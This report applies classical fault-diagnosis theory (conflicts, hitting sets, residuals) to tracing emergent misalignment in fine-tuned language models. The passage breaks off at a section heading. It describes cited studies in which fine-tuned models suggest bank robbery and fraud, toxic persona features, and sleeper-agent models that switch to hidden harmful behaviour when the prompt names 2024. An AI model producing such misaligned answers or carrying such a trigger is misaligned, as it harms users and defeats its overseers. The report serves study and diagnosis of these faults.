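# Classical fault diagnosis applied to locating the source of model misbehavior

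## What is fault diagnosis, and what parts does a language model have?

Fault diagnosis is the branch of engineering that uses the way a system misbehaves to work out which part is responsible. Engineers developed its formal methods for digital circuits, factories, aircraft and spacecraft. A large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, is a more unusual system to diagnose, but people who deal with its misbehavior also need to know which part is responsible.

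OpenAI researchers deliberately produced a clear case. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the company's model GPT-4o (trained it further on a small, specialized dataset) using 6,000 questions about car maintenance, each with a wrong answer. When a user asked the resulting model for ten ways to make money quickly, a request unrelated to cars, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Fine-tuning on correct answers to the same questions did not have this effect.

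*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) calls this emergent misalignment. The same researchers had found it earlier in a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to write insecure code, which gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions, compared with 0% for the original model.

An engineer can look for the source of a model's misbehavior in the training data, in the network's stored numbers, or in what happens inside the network while it produces an answer. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) looks in the training data of OLMo 3 7B, a small open model that gave over 95% aligned answers before training on wrong advice and over 40% misaligned answers afterward. Explanations from different places can all be correct. If a soldering mistake burns out a gate in a radio, the mistake and the burnt-out gate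 are both causes of the radio's failure, and an engineer may want to know about either.

### Detecting, locating, repairing

Control engineers treat detecting, isolating and repairing a fault as separate tasks, though in everyday use "debugging" covers all three. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), defines fault detection as determining whether a fault is present and when it began. Fault isolation follows detection and determines the fault's kind and location.

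In the GPT-4o case, Wang and colleagues detected misbehavior by giving each model 44 prompts and having another copy of GPT-4o score the answers for malicious intent or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. To locate the source, they compared the network's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and narrowed 2.1 million candidate patterns to 1,000. They then tested each of these by artificially strengthening it, which reduced the list to ten. They named the pattern with the strongest effect on the behavior the "toxic persona".

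They tried to repair the version of the model trained on insecure code. Retraining it on about 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. This repair didn't use the location of the fault, so anyone with some good training data could have done it without examining the model's internals. Retraining on correct health advice worked nearly as well, lowering the score to 0.5%, but the resulting model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The misalignment score alone would not have shown that more of the original behavior remained.

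Knowing where a fault arises can also improve detection. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the model still scored zero on the 44-prompt test, but the toxic persona pattern was already measurably more active.

Calling part of the bad-advice model faulty stretches the word "fault". IFAC defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of some property of the system from its acceptable, usual or standard condition. A network can have a fault in this sense. *BitFlipScope* (2025) deals with memory errors that flip bits in a language model's stored numbers. Its method finds the corrupted block, and copying the right numbers back from a clean model restores accuracy completely. Where no clean copy exists, reducing the damaged block's influence recovers over 80% of the lost performance. The bad-advice model has no such damage. It does every multiplication correctly, and its stored numbers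 are exactly those that training produced. Calling a part of it "responsible" can only mean something weaker, roughly that changing this part would stop the behavior.

### Two traditions

Two research communities developed the formal methods, with very little contact for most of that time, as Biswas, Cordier and colleagues (2004) recount in *Diagnosis of Complex Systems*. One belongs to artificial intelligence and works by logic. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, represents a device by a list of components and a system description, a set of logical sentences stating how the components connect and how each behaves when it works. For an AND gate the sentence is

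$$\text{ANDG}(x) \wedge \neg \text{AB}(x) \rightarrow \text{out}(x) = \text{and}(\text{in}_1(x), \text{in}_2(x))$$

or in words: if $x$ is an AND gate and $x$ is not abnormal, its output is the AND of its two inputs. If an observation contradicts the assumption that nothing is abnormal, the diagnostician drops that assumption for as few components as will remove the contradiction. (The efficient way to do this goes through conflicts, sets of components that cannot all be working, and candidates, sets whose failure would account for every symptom.)

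The other tradition belongs to control engineering and compares sensor readings with equations. Cordier, Dague and colleagues, in *A comparative analysis of AI and control theory approaches to model-based diagnosis*, apply both methods to a circuit of three multipliers and two adders. Its first output should be $f = ac + bd$, so the engineer computes the residual $r = f - (ac + bd)$. If $ac$ and $bd$ are both 6 and the sensor reads $f = 10$, then $r = -2$, which indicates a fault. Detection means deciding whether a residual is further from zero than noise would explain. Isolation means comparing the pattern of zero and nonzero residuals with the pattern that each possible fault would leave. Cordier and colleagues prove that the two traditions reach the same diagnoses when they make the same assumptions about how faults show themselves. Both need a description of what each part does when it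 is working, but not a catalogue of the ways it can break.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running total that passes up through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the total twice, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the arithmetic:

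$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_h \text{Attn}_h(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

The first addition comes from the attention heads. Each head takes the streams at the current and earlier tokens, weights them by relevance, and adds a transformed mixture to the stream at the current token. Heads are the only parts that carry information between token positions. The second addition comes from the feed-forward block, which handles each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. Each number that comes out of the nonlinear function is called a neuron. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities and draws the next token from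 them.

Since everything enters the stream by addition, the final scores are a sum, with one term for each head, one for each feed-forward block and one for the original token vector (a normalization step complicates this a little). This helps in assigning blame, but only partly, because a head in layer 20 computes its term from a stream to which all the earlier layers have already contributed. The head may directly raise the harmful word's score, but only because of something that happened in layer 5. Almost any component in a transformer can affect any later one, unlike in a circuit, where the wiring limits which parts can affect which.

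The rest of this report depends on the distinction between weights and activations. The weights are the numbers in the model's matrices. Training sets them, and they don't change while the model is in use. The activations are the numbers the network computes from those weights and a particular input, so they differ from prompt to prompt and from token to token. Fine-tuning on wrong car advice changed GPT-4o's weights, and a flipped bit also changes a weight. After the fine-tuning, the activations in one run produced the answer about bank robbery. The toxic persona is a pattern of activations.

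### Changing a part to see what it does

Reading an activation is a measurement and doesn't change the run. To learn whether the value affects the output, a researcher has to change it and see whether the output changes, which is an intervention.

Ablation is the intervention that removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. For example, one could set a single head's output to zero, run the money question again and see whether "rob a bank" has become less probable. Later layers may never receive a zero there in normal use, which is a reason to prefer the average. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) bases its definition of a cause on this second version, called mean ablation. Under that definition, a pattern of activations has a causal role in an answer if replacing it with its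 average over many prompts would make that answer less likely. Pruning makes an ablation permanent. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct fine-tuned on bad medical or risky financial advice give substantially more aligned answers with pruning aimed at the misalignment than without it.

Activation patching replaces an activation with the corresponding one from another run. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes the standard example, a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues. A model that reads "The Space Needle" predicts "Seattle". The experimenters add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" drops. They then copy one activation at a time from the clean run into the noisy one and record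 how much of the lost probability returns. The activations that restored it were in feed-forward blocks at the words "Space Needle" and, in later layers, in attention at the final token. Unlike ablation, which shows whether the network needs a part, patching shows whether the part carries the information that differs between two runs.

Heads and neurons are parts of the architecture, but they are often poor units for locating a fault, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore also work with features, which are directions in activation space that correspond to some property of the input or of the model's behavior. Neurons respond to unrelated things because of superposition, which means that the model stores more features than it has neurons. The toxic persona feature, for example, is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding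 a multiple of its direction to GPT-4o's activations, a technique called steering, makes the ordinary model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppresses such answers in the fine-tuned models.

The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network trained on a model's activations. It converts an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $a$, in which nearly all entries are zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from it. Training minimizes

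$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction and the second penalizes using many features at once. Zhang and colleagues give typical list lengths of 16 to 128 times the length of the original vector. They also warn that the reconstruction is never quite the original, so whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild is invisible to anyone who searches among its features. OpenAI describes the features as "often human-interpretable", and that "often" deserves to be taken literally.

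The responsible feature may also be one that weakened. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the features that weakened most after training on bad advice. Several of them relate to a helpful assistant persona and have a causal link to aligned behavior, so the misalignment may come partly from their weakening.

### Classical notions and their counterparts

Zhang and colleagues already classify the methods for locating responsible components as "diagnosis". The more detailed correspondences between individual concepts in fault diagnosis and language models are inferences from the definitions in each field, and some are much safer than others.

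Measurement carries over best. In *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, de Kleer and Williams (1987) have to assume that taking a measurement does not disturb the device. In a network this is true, since the software copies a number, and anyone who has the weights can read every activation. (The classical literature calls this a "probe", but in interpretability, probing usually means training a small classifier on activations.) Observation also carries over, provided that the observation is either one particular sampled text or a rate over many, because the random draw of each token makes a model's answers vary. De Kleer and Williams exclude parts that spontaneously change their behavior, whereas Dupre la Tour and Mossing worked with prompts that drew both good and bad answers from the same model.

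De Kleer and Williams define a symptom as a difference between an observation and a prediction derived from the system description. In the GPT-4o case, the expectation came from a grader's rubric instead. Wang and colleagues used a stricter rubric than Betley and colleagues, so the same answer can count as a symptom under one rubric but not the other.

Of the parts of a classical diagnosis problem, the system description has the weakest counterpart in a language model. The weights completely specify what the network computes, but nobody has written down what head 7 in layer 12 is supposed to do. De Kleer and Williams distinguish troubleshooting, which presumes that the model of the device is right and the device is wrong, from theory formation, which presumes that the device is right and the model of it is wrong. Interpretability research is mostly theory formation, but someone looking for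 the cause of a harmful answer wants to troubleshoot.

| Classical notion | In a circuit | Nearest counterpart in a language model | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | A gate or an adder | An attention head, neuron, layer or feature | Doubtful: the investigator picks the unit, and features depend on the autoencoder |
| System description | Wiring diagram plus a rule for each working part | Architecture and weights | Very doubtful: no rule states what a part should do |
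| Observation | Input and output values | A prompt and one sampled answer | Yes, but repeated runs can differ |
| Symptom | Output of 10 where the description predicts 12 | An answer graded as harmful or wrong | Doubtful: the expectation comes from a rubric |
| Measurement | A probe on a wire | Reading an activation | Yes for the number, less surely for its meaning |

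## How does classical diagnosis turn a symptom into a list of suspects?

The classical method works from two things alone: the rules for the working parts and the readings.

### One wrong output

De Kleer and Williams demonstrate the method on the circuit of three multipliers and two adders from the previous section. Its inputs are $A=3$, $B=2$, $C=2$, $D=3$ and $E=3$.

| Component | Rule when working | Predicted value | Reading |
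|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | $X = A \times C$ | 6 | none |
| M2 | $Y = B \times D$ | 6 | none |
| M3 | $Z = C \times E$ | 6 | none |
| A1 | $F = X + Y$ | 12 | 10 |
| A2 | $G = Y + Z$ | 12 | 12 |

If M1, M2 and A1 all worked, M1 and M2 would each output 6 and A1 would add them to give $F = 12$. But $F$ is 10, so at least one of the three is broken, and {A1, M1, M2} is a conflict. The prediction $F = 12$ does not depend on M3 or A2, so this symptom gives no reason to suspect them.

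The second conflict is harder to spot because $G$ has the correct value. If A1 and M1 work, $X$ is 6, and since A1's output is 10, its other input $Y$ must be 4. If M3 and A2 also work, $Z$ is 6 and $G$ would be $4 + 6 = 10$. But $G$ is 12, so A1, A2, M1 and M3 cannot all be working. Signals in a real adder never travel from output to input, but the engineer can reason backward through A1 because the rule $F = X + Y$ is an equation and can be solved for any of its terms.

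De Kleer and Williams automated this reasoning in a program called the General Diagnostic Engine. For each value it derives, the program stores the smallest sets of components that the value depends on. For example, $Y = 4$ depends on A1 and M1 together. $Y = 6$ can be derived from M2 alone, or from A2 and M3 together by working back from $G$. Whenever the program derives two different values for the same point, the components behind both values together form a conflict. Comparing $Y = 4$ with the two derivations of $Y = 6$ gives the two conflicts above. If the program misses an inference, it may find too few conflicts and leave too many suspects, but it never wrongly rules out a component.

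A candidate must share at least one member with every conflict. Before any readings, the only minimal candidate is the empty set, meaning that nothing is broken. When the program finds a new conflict, it keeps every candidate that already contains a member of that conflict. It replaces each of the others with larger versions, each with one member of the conflict added, and discards any that contain a smaller candidate.

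| After reading | New conflict | Minimal candidates | Sets still possible, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | none | { } | 32 |
| $F = 10$ | {A1, M1, M2} | {A1}, {M1}, {M2} | 28 |
| $G = 12$ | {A1, A2, M1, M3} | {A1}, {M1}, {A2, M2}, {M2, M3} | 27 |

The second reading keeps {A1} and {M1} as candidates but rules out {M2}. A broken M2 could explain $F$ by outputting 4, but then $G$ would be 10. The program therefore tries M2 together with each member of the new conflict. It drops {A1, M2} and {M1, M2} because they contain the smaller candidates {A1} and {M1}, which leaves {A2, M2} and {M2, M3}. In both of these, a second fault happens to cancel the effect of M2's fault at $G$.

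The list of minimal candidates has grown from three to four, even though the engineer knows more than before. Five components give $2^5 = 32$ possible sets of broken parts, and the last column shows that the reading of $G$ eliminated exactly one of them. An engineer willing to assume a single fault could simply take the components common to both conflicts, A1 and M1.

### The general theorem

Reiter proved that this procedure works for any device that one can describe in a suitable logic. In Reiter's notation, SD is the system description, COMPONENTS is the list of components, OBS is the set of observations, such as $F = 10$, and $\text{AB}(c)$ again means that component $c$ is abnormal. A diagnosis is then a minimal set $\Delta$ of components for which

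$$\text{SD} \cup \text{OBS} \cup \{\text{AB}(c) : c \in \Delta\} \cup \{\neg\text{AB}(c) : c \in \text{COMPONENTS} \setminus \Delta\}$$

is consistent. In words, one can suppose that everything in $\Delta$ is broken and everything else works without contradicting the readings. De Kleer and Williams call such a set a minimal candidate. Reiter requires minimality because blaming every component would also remove the contradiction, and nobody would learn anything from it. (*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) recasts this definition in terms of actual causality, a formal account of what caused a particular event.)

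Reiter's central theorem is that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the collection of conflicts (a hitting set shares at least one member with every conflict).

To prove this, suppose $\Delta$ misses some conflict. Then we're assuming that every member of that conflict works, which is a contradiction, so $\Delta$ can't be a diagnosis. Now suppose $\Delta$ hits every conflict. The components outside $\Delta$ can't contain a conflict, since $\Delta$ would have missed it, so we can consistently assume that they all work. A set therefore hits every conflict exactly when we can consistently assume that everything outside it works, so the smallest sets with one property are the smallest sets with the other.

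Classical diagnosis has two steps. The first, finding conflicts, requires a reasoner suited to the device, such as one for arithmetic or Boolean algebra. The second, turning conflicts into diagnoses, is pure combinatorics and is the same for every device. Reiter's examples of rules include one for the normal heart rate of an adult, but without a rule of some kind, no reading can contradict anything.

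### Searching for hitting sets, and a bug in the search

Finding a conflict can take a lot of computation, so Reiter's algorithm searches for one only when it needs one. For the five-component circuit, suppose the first search returns {A1, M1, M2}. The algorithm starts a tree with a branch for each member. On the A1 branch, it sets A1 aside and checks whether the other four components still contain a conflict. They don't, so {A1} is a diagnosis, and the same happens with M1. On the M2 branch, the search returns the other conflict, {A1, A2, M1, M3}, so that branch splits into four. The algorithm closes two of these without searching, because they contain the diagnoses {A1} and {M1}, and the remaining two give the diagnoses {A2, M2} and {M2, M3}. The whole process takes six searches. Since the tree grows one level at a time, single faults come out first, and an engineer who considers triple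 faults too unlikely can stop at the second level.

Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson showed in *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis* that the algorithm as Reiter published it can lose diagnoses. Their small counterexample has the conflicts {a, b}, {b, c}, {a, c}, {b, d} and {b}, for which the correct diagnoses are {a, b} and {b, c}. The tree reaches the diagnosis {a, b} by two routes, through a then b and through b then a. One of Reiter's shortcuts closes the second route as a duplicate. The search later finds the conflict {b}, which makes the conflict {a, b} at the root unnecessarily large. Another shortcut then deletes the root's "a" branch and everything below it, including the only remaining copy of the diagnosis {a, b}.

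Greiner and colleagues fixed this by storing each set once, in a graph where a node can have two parents, so deleting one parent leaves the node attached to the other. The error did not affect the theorem, and it cannot occur if every request returns a minimal conflict. Otherwise, two shortcuts that are each sensible alone can together drop a correct answer without warning, even though the algorithm was meant to find them all.

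### What a broken part is allowed to do

So far the system description has covered only normal behavior. Engineers call this a weak fault model. *A Unified Framework for Runtime Verification and Model-Based Diagnosis in LOLA* (2026) states that, in such a model, a set of components is a diagnosis (here not necessarily a minimal one) if and only if it contains a minimal diagnosis. Each rule has the form "if this component is healthy, then it behaves like so", and the component's health appears nowhere else. Calling one more component broken therefore just deletes a rule, which can't create a contradiction, so four minimal candidates are enough to represent all 27 possible diagnoses in the circuit.

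The drawback is that this method allows a broken part to behave in any way. De Kleer and Williams complain in *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes* that it treats a light bulb that stays lit without electricity as no less plausible than a burnt-out one.

Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Diagnosis with Multiple Observations*, present a C program that should print the largest of three numbers but has a mistake in each of its three if-conditions, on lines 5, 8 and 11. An existing method called BugAssist diagnoses each failing test separately and then selects the most frequent diagnosis. It wrongly identifies lines 4 and 13, which read the input and print one of the numbers. If line 4 can do anything, the program may have read any numbers at all, which leaves very little of the wrong output to explain. Preferring smaller sets of suspects doesn't help, because the wrong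 diagnosis has two lines and the right one has three. Orvalho and colleagues suggest giving priority to suspects in the program's logic over its input and output statements, which requires knowledge about programs that the weak model doesn't contain.

The alternative is to describe how parts break. De Kleer and Williams built a second program, Sherlock, in which every component has several modes, each with its own rule. An inverter, a gate that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, can be good, stuck at 0, stuck at 1, or in an unknown mode from which no behavior can be predicted. The unknown mode covers unforeseen failures. Earlier programs with fixed lists of failures either gave up on these or requested useless measurements.

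Their example has three inverters in a row, A, B and C. The input is 0, so the output should be 1, but it is 0. Under a weak model, all three are equally suspect. Suppose A and B nearly always fail by sticking at 1, and C by sticking at 0. A's output should be 1 here anyway, so its usual failure would not cause the symptom, but the usual failure of either B or C would. After a second test, on which the circuit gives the right output, Sherlock assigns a probability of 45% to B being stuck at 1, 45% to C being stuck at 0, and about 6% to A being stuck at 0.

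However, a fault mode replaces a broken component's rule with another rule instead of deleting it, so a superset of a candidate is no longer always a candidate. For example, take two inverters in a row, where a broken inverter always passes its input through unchanged. With input 0, a working pair outputs 0. If the pair outputs 1, either inverter could be broken, but not both, because two broken inverters would also output 0. {First} and {second} are therefore candidates, but {first, second} isn't.

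De Kleer and Williams concede that minimal candidates are now "virtually meaningless" as a summary. The number of possibilities also rises from $2^n$ to $k^n$ for $n$ components with $k$ modes each, so the three inverters have 64 instead of 8. They tested Sherlock on circuits of up to 400 gates with four modes each, which have far too many possibilities to list. The program focuses on the most probable candidates, usually about five, and ignores any that are less than a hundredth as probable as the best one.

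### How hard the search is

Finding one minimal candidate is easy if each consistency check is easy. Under a weak model, an algorithm can start by assuming every component is broken, then mark components healthy one at a time, undoing any change that causes a contradiction. The components still marked broken at the end form a minimal candidate.

Almost every other diagnosis problem is computationally hard. *A Novel SAT-Based Approach to Model Based Diagnosis* (Metodi, Stern and colleagues, 2014) summarizes known results showing that finding a second minimal candidate is NP-hard, and so is finding even one candidate with the fewest possible members. No known algorithm solves an NP-hard problem quickly in every case, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. To confirm that the smallest explanation in a system of 1,000 components has five members, an algorithm has to rule out every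 set of four, and there are more than ten billion of those. For arbitrary logical models, the problem is complete for $\Sigma_2^P$, a class that contains NP and is probably larger.

These are worst cases, and real circuits are often easier to diagnose. Researchers measure progress on two collections of benchmark circuits, ISCAS-85 and 74XXX, and the largest circuit has 3,512 components. Feldman, Provan and van Gemund's *Computing Minimal Diagnoses by Greedy Stochastic Search* describes SAFARI, a program that isn't guaranteed to find the smallest candidate. It starts from a random candidate and changes randomly chosen components from broken to healthy, keeping each change only if the result stays consistent. By the superset property, any candidate that isn't minimal remains a candidate after some single component is removed, so the search can always continue until the candidate is minimal.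 In practice, SAFARI stops after eight failed attempts in a row, so it sometimes stops too early. On the largest circuit, it found a candidate for every test, in under seven seconds each. With a limit of one minute per test, one exact algorithm solved 4% of these tests and another solved none.

Metodi and colleagues later recovered the guarantee. They translated the problem into Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the question of whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Very fast general-purpose solvers exist for SAT. Their program found a smallest candidate for every test in the standard collections, some with as many as 31 broken components. On the largest circuit, it took about one second on average. Only 13% of SAFARI's answers for that circuit were as small as possible, and its answers there averaged 1.68 times the smallest possible size.

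Part of this success comes from the wiring. If every path from gate X to the circuit's outputs passes through gate G, then blaming G can explain anything that blaming X can. The program therefore searches only for candidates made of gates like G and fills in the alternatives afterward. On one circuit of 383 gates, it found an average of about ten such candidates per test, which expanded to about 963,000 equally small explanations. So a fast solver can still leave the engineer with a long list. Telling those explanations apart would require a measurement inside the circuit, because the output readings don't distinguish between them.

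Diagnosis is still difficult when there are many faults and many observations. Orvalho and colleagues made 12,147 faulty versions of the ISCAS-85 circuits, each with up to 50 faults and 10 to 50 failing observations. An existing method based on hitting sets did best, solving 80% of them within half an hour. Their own method solved 74%, though it did better than the existing one on C programs written by students.

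### The same circuit with residuals

Control engineers would do much of this work before anything breaks. They combine the rules for the components into equations that contain only inputs and outputs, and each equation gives a residual. Cordier and colleagues derive three for the five-component circuit:

$$r_1 = F - AC - BD, \qquad r_2 = G - BD - CE, \qquad r_3 = F - G - AC + CE$$

The third comes from subtracting the second from the first, which removes $BD$, so the third doesn't depend on M2. The engineer then records which components each residual depends on in a signature matrix, where a 1 means that a fault in the component should make the residual nonzero.

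| Residual | A1 | A2 | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $r_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $r_3$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With $F = 10$ and $G = 12$, the residuals are $-2$, $0$ and $-2$, which gives the pattern 1, 0, 1. The engineer looks for columns with this pattern and finds A1 and M1. In the logical method, the engineer reads the same table by rows. The two conflicts are the components marked 1 in the row for $r_1$ (A1, M1 and M2) and those marked 1 in the row for $r_3$ (A1, A2, M1 and M3).

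But the column method doesn't return {A2, M2} or {M2, M3}, because it treats $r_2 = 0$ as proof that A2, M2 and M3 are all working. Cordier and colleagues call this inference exoneration. It is unsafe because two errors can cancel, and because a broken part can produce the right value on some inputs, as an inverter stuck at 1 does when its input is 0. If the engineer reads each 1 in the matrix as "may disturb this residual" instead of "will disturb it", the method also returns the two missing candidates.

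Exoneration shortens the list of suspects but sometimes clears the part that is broken. Without exoneration, that part stays on the list, along with many others. An engineer can also decide whether to exonerate each component separately, since Cordier and colleagues show that the two methods still agree when exoneration applies to only some entries of the matrix.

### What the method takes for granted

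De Kleer and Williams are unusually open about what the General Diagnostic Engine assumes. They list three assumptions near the start of their paper and add a fourth, about independence, when they introduce probabilities.

- Taking a measurement has no effect on the device. Otherwise two readings taken one after the other might describe two different devices.
- Once the engineer has measured a value, it stays the same. This rules out components with memory and faults that come and go. The second conflict in the circuit depends on it, because the argument combines $F = 10$ with a later reading of $G$.
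- The output of a broken component carries no information. Where a candidate makes no prediction about a value, the program treats all $m$ possible values as equally likely and gives each a probability of $1/m$. De Kleer and Williams do not assume that a broken component misbehaves on every input.
- Components fail independently of one another. The probability of a candidate before any readings is then a product, with one factor for each component:

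$$p(\Delta) = \prod_{c \in \Delta} p_c \prod_{c \notin \Delta} (1 - p_c)$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that component $c$ fails.

The assumption that components fail independently justifies the preference for small candidates. If each component has a 1% chance of being broken, the formula makes {A1} 99 times as probable as {A2, M2} before anyone takes a reading. The program also uses these probabilities to choose its next measurement. If a single cause, such as a power surge, tends to break A2 and M2 together, the factor of 99 is wrong and the pair may be the better suspect. De Kleer and Williams say they could extend the method to dependent faults, but would need "voluminous data" on which parts fail together.

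## What can serve as the specification of a trained network?

In the five-component circuit, the reading $F = 10$ was a symptom only because the design called for 12. De Kleer and Williams define troubleshooting a circuit as finding out why a "correctly designed" piece of equipment doesn't work as intended, so the fault is whatever makes that piece differ from its design. A trained network has a design only at a higher level. Its developers chose the number of layers, the data and the rule for updating the weights. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a model learns and not what it learns.

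A clean copy of the trained weights, used as the system description, can expose a flipped bit but not anything that training put there. Under this description, the rule for each head is to multiply by the matrices that training produced. For the GPT-4o fine-tuned on wrong car advice, given the request for quick money and the same random draws, the description predicts the answer about robbing a bank word for word. Prediction and observation agree, so there is no conflict, and under Reiter's definition the only diagnosis is the empty set.

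This makes it hard to say whether diagnosing a misbehaving network is troubleshooting, which assumes the description is correct, or theory formation, which assumes the device is. Every part of the bad-advice model does what training made it do, which suggests theory formation, but its developers want to change the network, which suggests troubleshooting. The closest engineering case is probably a circuit built exactly to a faulty diagram, which the classical method excludes because it assumes the device was "correctly designed".

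Researchers instead choose another standard of normal behavior and treat departures from it as suspicious. A poor choice can implicate working components or hide a real fault, as the circuit shows. Suppose all five components work, so $F$ and $G$ both read 12, but the engineer's data sheet wrongly specifies that adder A2 adds an extra 1, which makes the predicted value of $G$ 13. The method of the previous section then finds the conflicts {A2, M2, M3} and {A1, A2, M1, M3}, and four minimal candidates: {A2}, {M3}, {A1, M2} and {M1, M2}. None of these is the correct answer, which is that nothing is broken. Now suppose A1 is broken and the engineer, who has no data sheet, compares the board with a second one that has the same broken adder. Both boards read $F = 10$ and $G = 12$, so the list of suspects is empty.

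### A judge that sees only outputs

In studies of emergent misalignment, the standard of normal behavior usually starts with a judge, a second language model that scores answers. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) follows a common rule that counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, above 50 for coherence.

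A judge can establish that there is a symptom, but it doesn't check any value inside the network. In classical diagnosis, a bad answer yields one conflict, which contains every component the answer depends on. A transformer's answer depends on nearly all of its components, so nearly every head, neuron or layer is a minimal candidate on its own. Collecting more bad answers doesn't help much, because each one yields roughly the same conflict.

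The judge's errors also help determine which models get investigated at all. The original evidence for emergent misalignment depends on two control experiments. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that models did not become broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on secure code or on insecure code framed as educational. The second control is more informative because it suggests that the vulnerable code alone is not the cause. But the measured rates are sensitive to the choice of questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that Betley and colleagues' 20% came from eight selected questions, and that the rate on their 48 pre-registered questions was 6%.

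Nadaf also repeated the comparison on the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a different judge and got the opposite result. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and models trained on the educational version, the control, did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. An investigator with only these scores would have looked for a fault in the control model. But the judge used only about ten distinct alignment scores, so the rate at a cutoff of 30 mostly reflected how often it gave one particular score. Nadaf therefore relied on a finer measure, the model's relative preference between a fixed misaligned answer and a fixed aligned one. By that measure, the first training step on insecure code pushed the model toward misaligned answers more strongly than the first step on the educational version did in 69% of the 75 prompt groups. The difference was small, about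 7% of the push that both datasets shared.

Vetter and colleagues defend their judge by citing a study in which the same setup agreed with two human annotators on 91% and 93% of answers. That is good agreement on individual answers, but it doesn't settle what "misaligned" should mean. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this kind of conceptual ambiguity, weak datasets and too few causal interventions lead researchers to overinterpret what models do. They also argue that many studies of misalignment, deception and sycophancy need stronger evidence before anyone bases deployment decisions on them.

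### A matched run on a harmless prompt

To get a reference value for every component, a researcher can run the same network on a prompt that it handles well. Activation patching then tests the differences. Barez and colleagues define the importance of a set of components $S$ on a prompt $x$ as

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]}))$$

where $M$ is some score for the output, such as how strongly the model favors the harmful word, and $\tilde h_S$ is the activations of $S$ in the reference run. A large $s_S(x)$ means that $S$ carries some of what distinguishes the two runs.

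This reference is only the value the head produced on another input, which may not be the value it should produce on this one. A question about quick money and a question about cooking pasta differ in topic, length and tone, so nearly every activation will differ for reasons unrelated to the fault, and many of the suspected components will be ones that just process the topic of money.

The remedy is to match the two runs closely. Barez and colleagues describe "sleeper agent" models that behave normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and switch to a hidden harmful behavior when it gives 2024, so the two prompts can be identical apart from the year. Even then, a component that only detects the year will differ between the runs, as it would in a healthy model.

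Nadaf also kept the model's answer fixed. The model read the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after an instruction describing the same speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, any difference in the activations over it had to come from who the model took to be speaking. Nadaf summarized the differences in each of four unrelated subject areas with four directions in activation space. The sets of directions for different areas overlapped by 0.513 on average, on a scale where 1 means that two sets span the same space. Random directions would have overlapped by less than 0.001.

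A contrast between formal and casual writing produced even more overlap across subjects, 0.801, so such overlap alone doesn't prove that the directions concern character. More convincingly, the persona directions overlapped with the style directions by only 0.182, so tone accounts for some of what this matched pair picks out, but not most of it.

Nadaf then removed the persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing the same number of random directions had no effect. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behavior the fine-tuning was meant to teach. The directions matter for the misbehavior, but they cannot be removed without also affecting what the model was meant to learn. All of these results come from one model.

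Comparing a fine-tuned model's misbehaving run with its run on a harmless prompt can also hide the cause. If fine-tuning raised a feature on both prompts, the rise cancels out, just as comparing two boards with the same broken adder would not reveal the fault. Wang and colleagues found that the features most relevant to emergent misalignment had risen so consistently that a feature's average activation on a single prompt could separate their misaligned models from their aligned ones. Detecting such a change requires a different model as the reference.

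### The same model before fine-tuning

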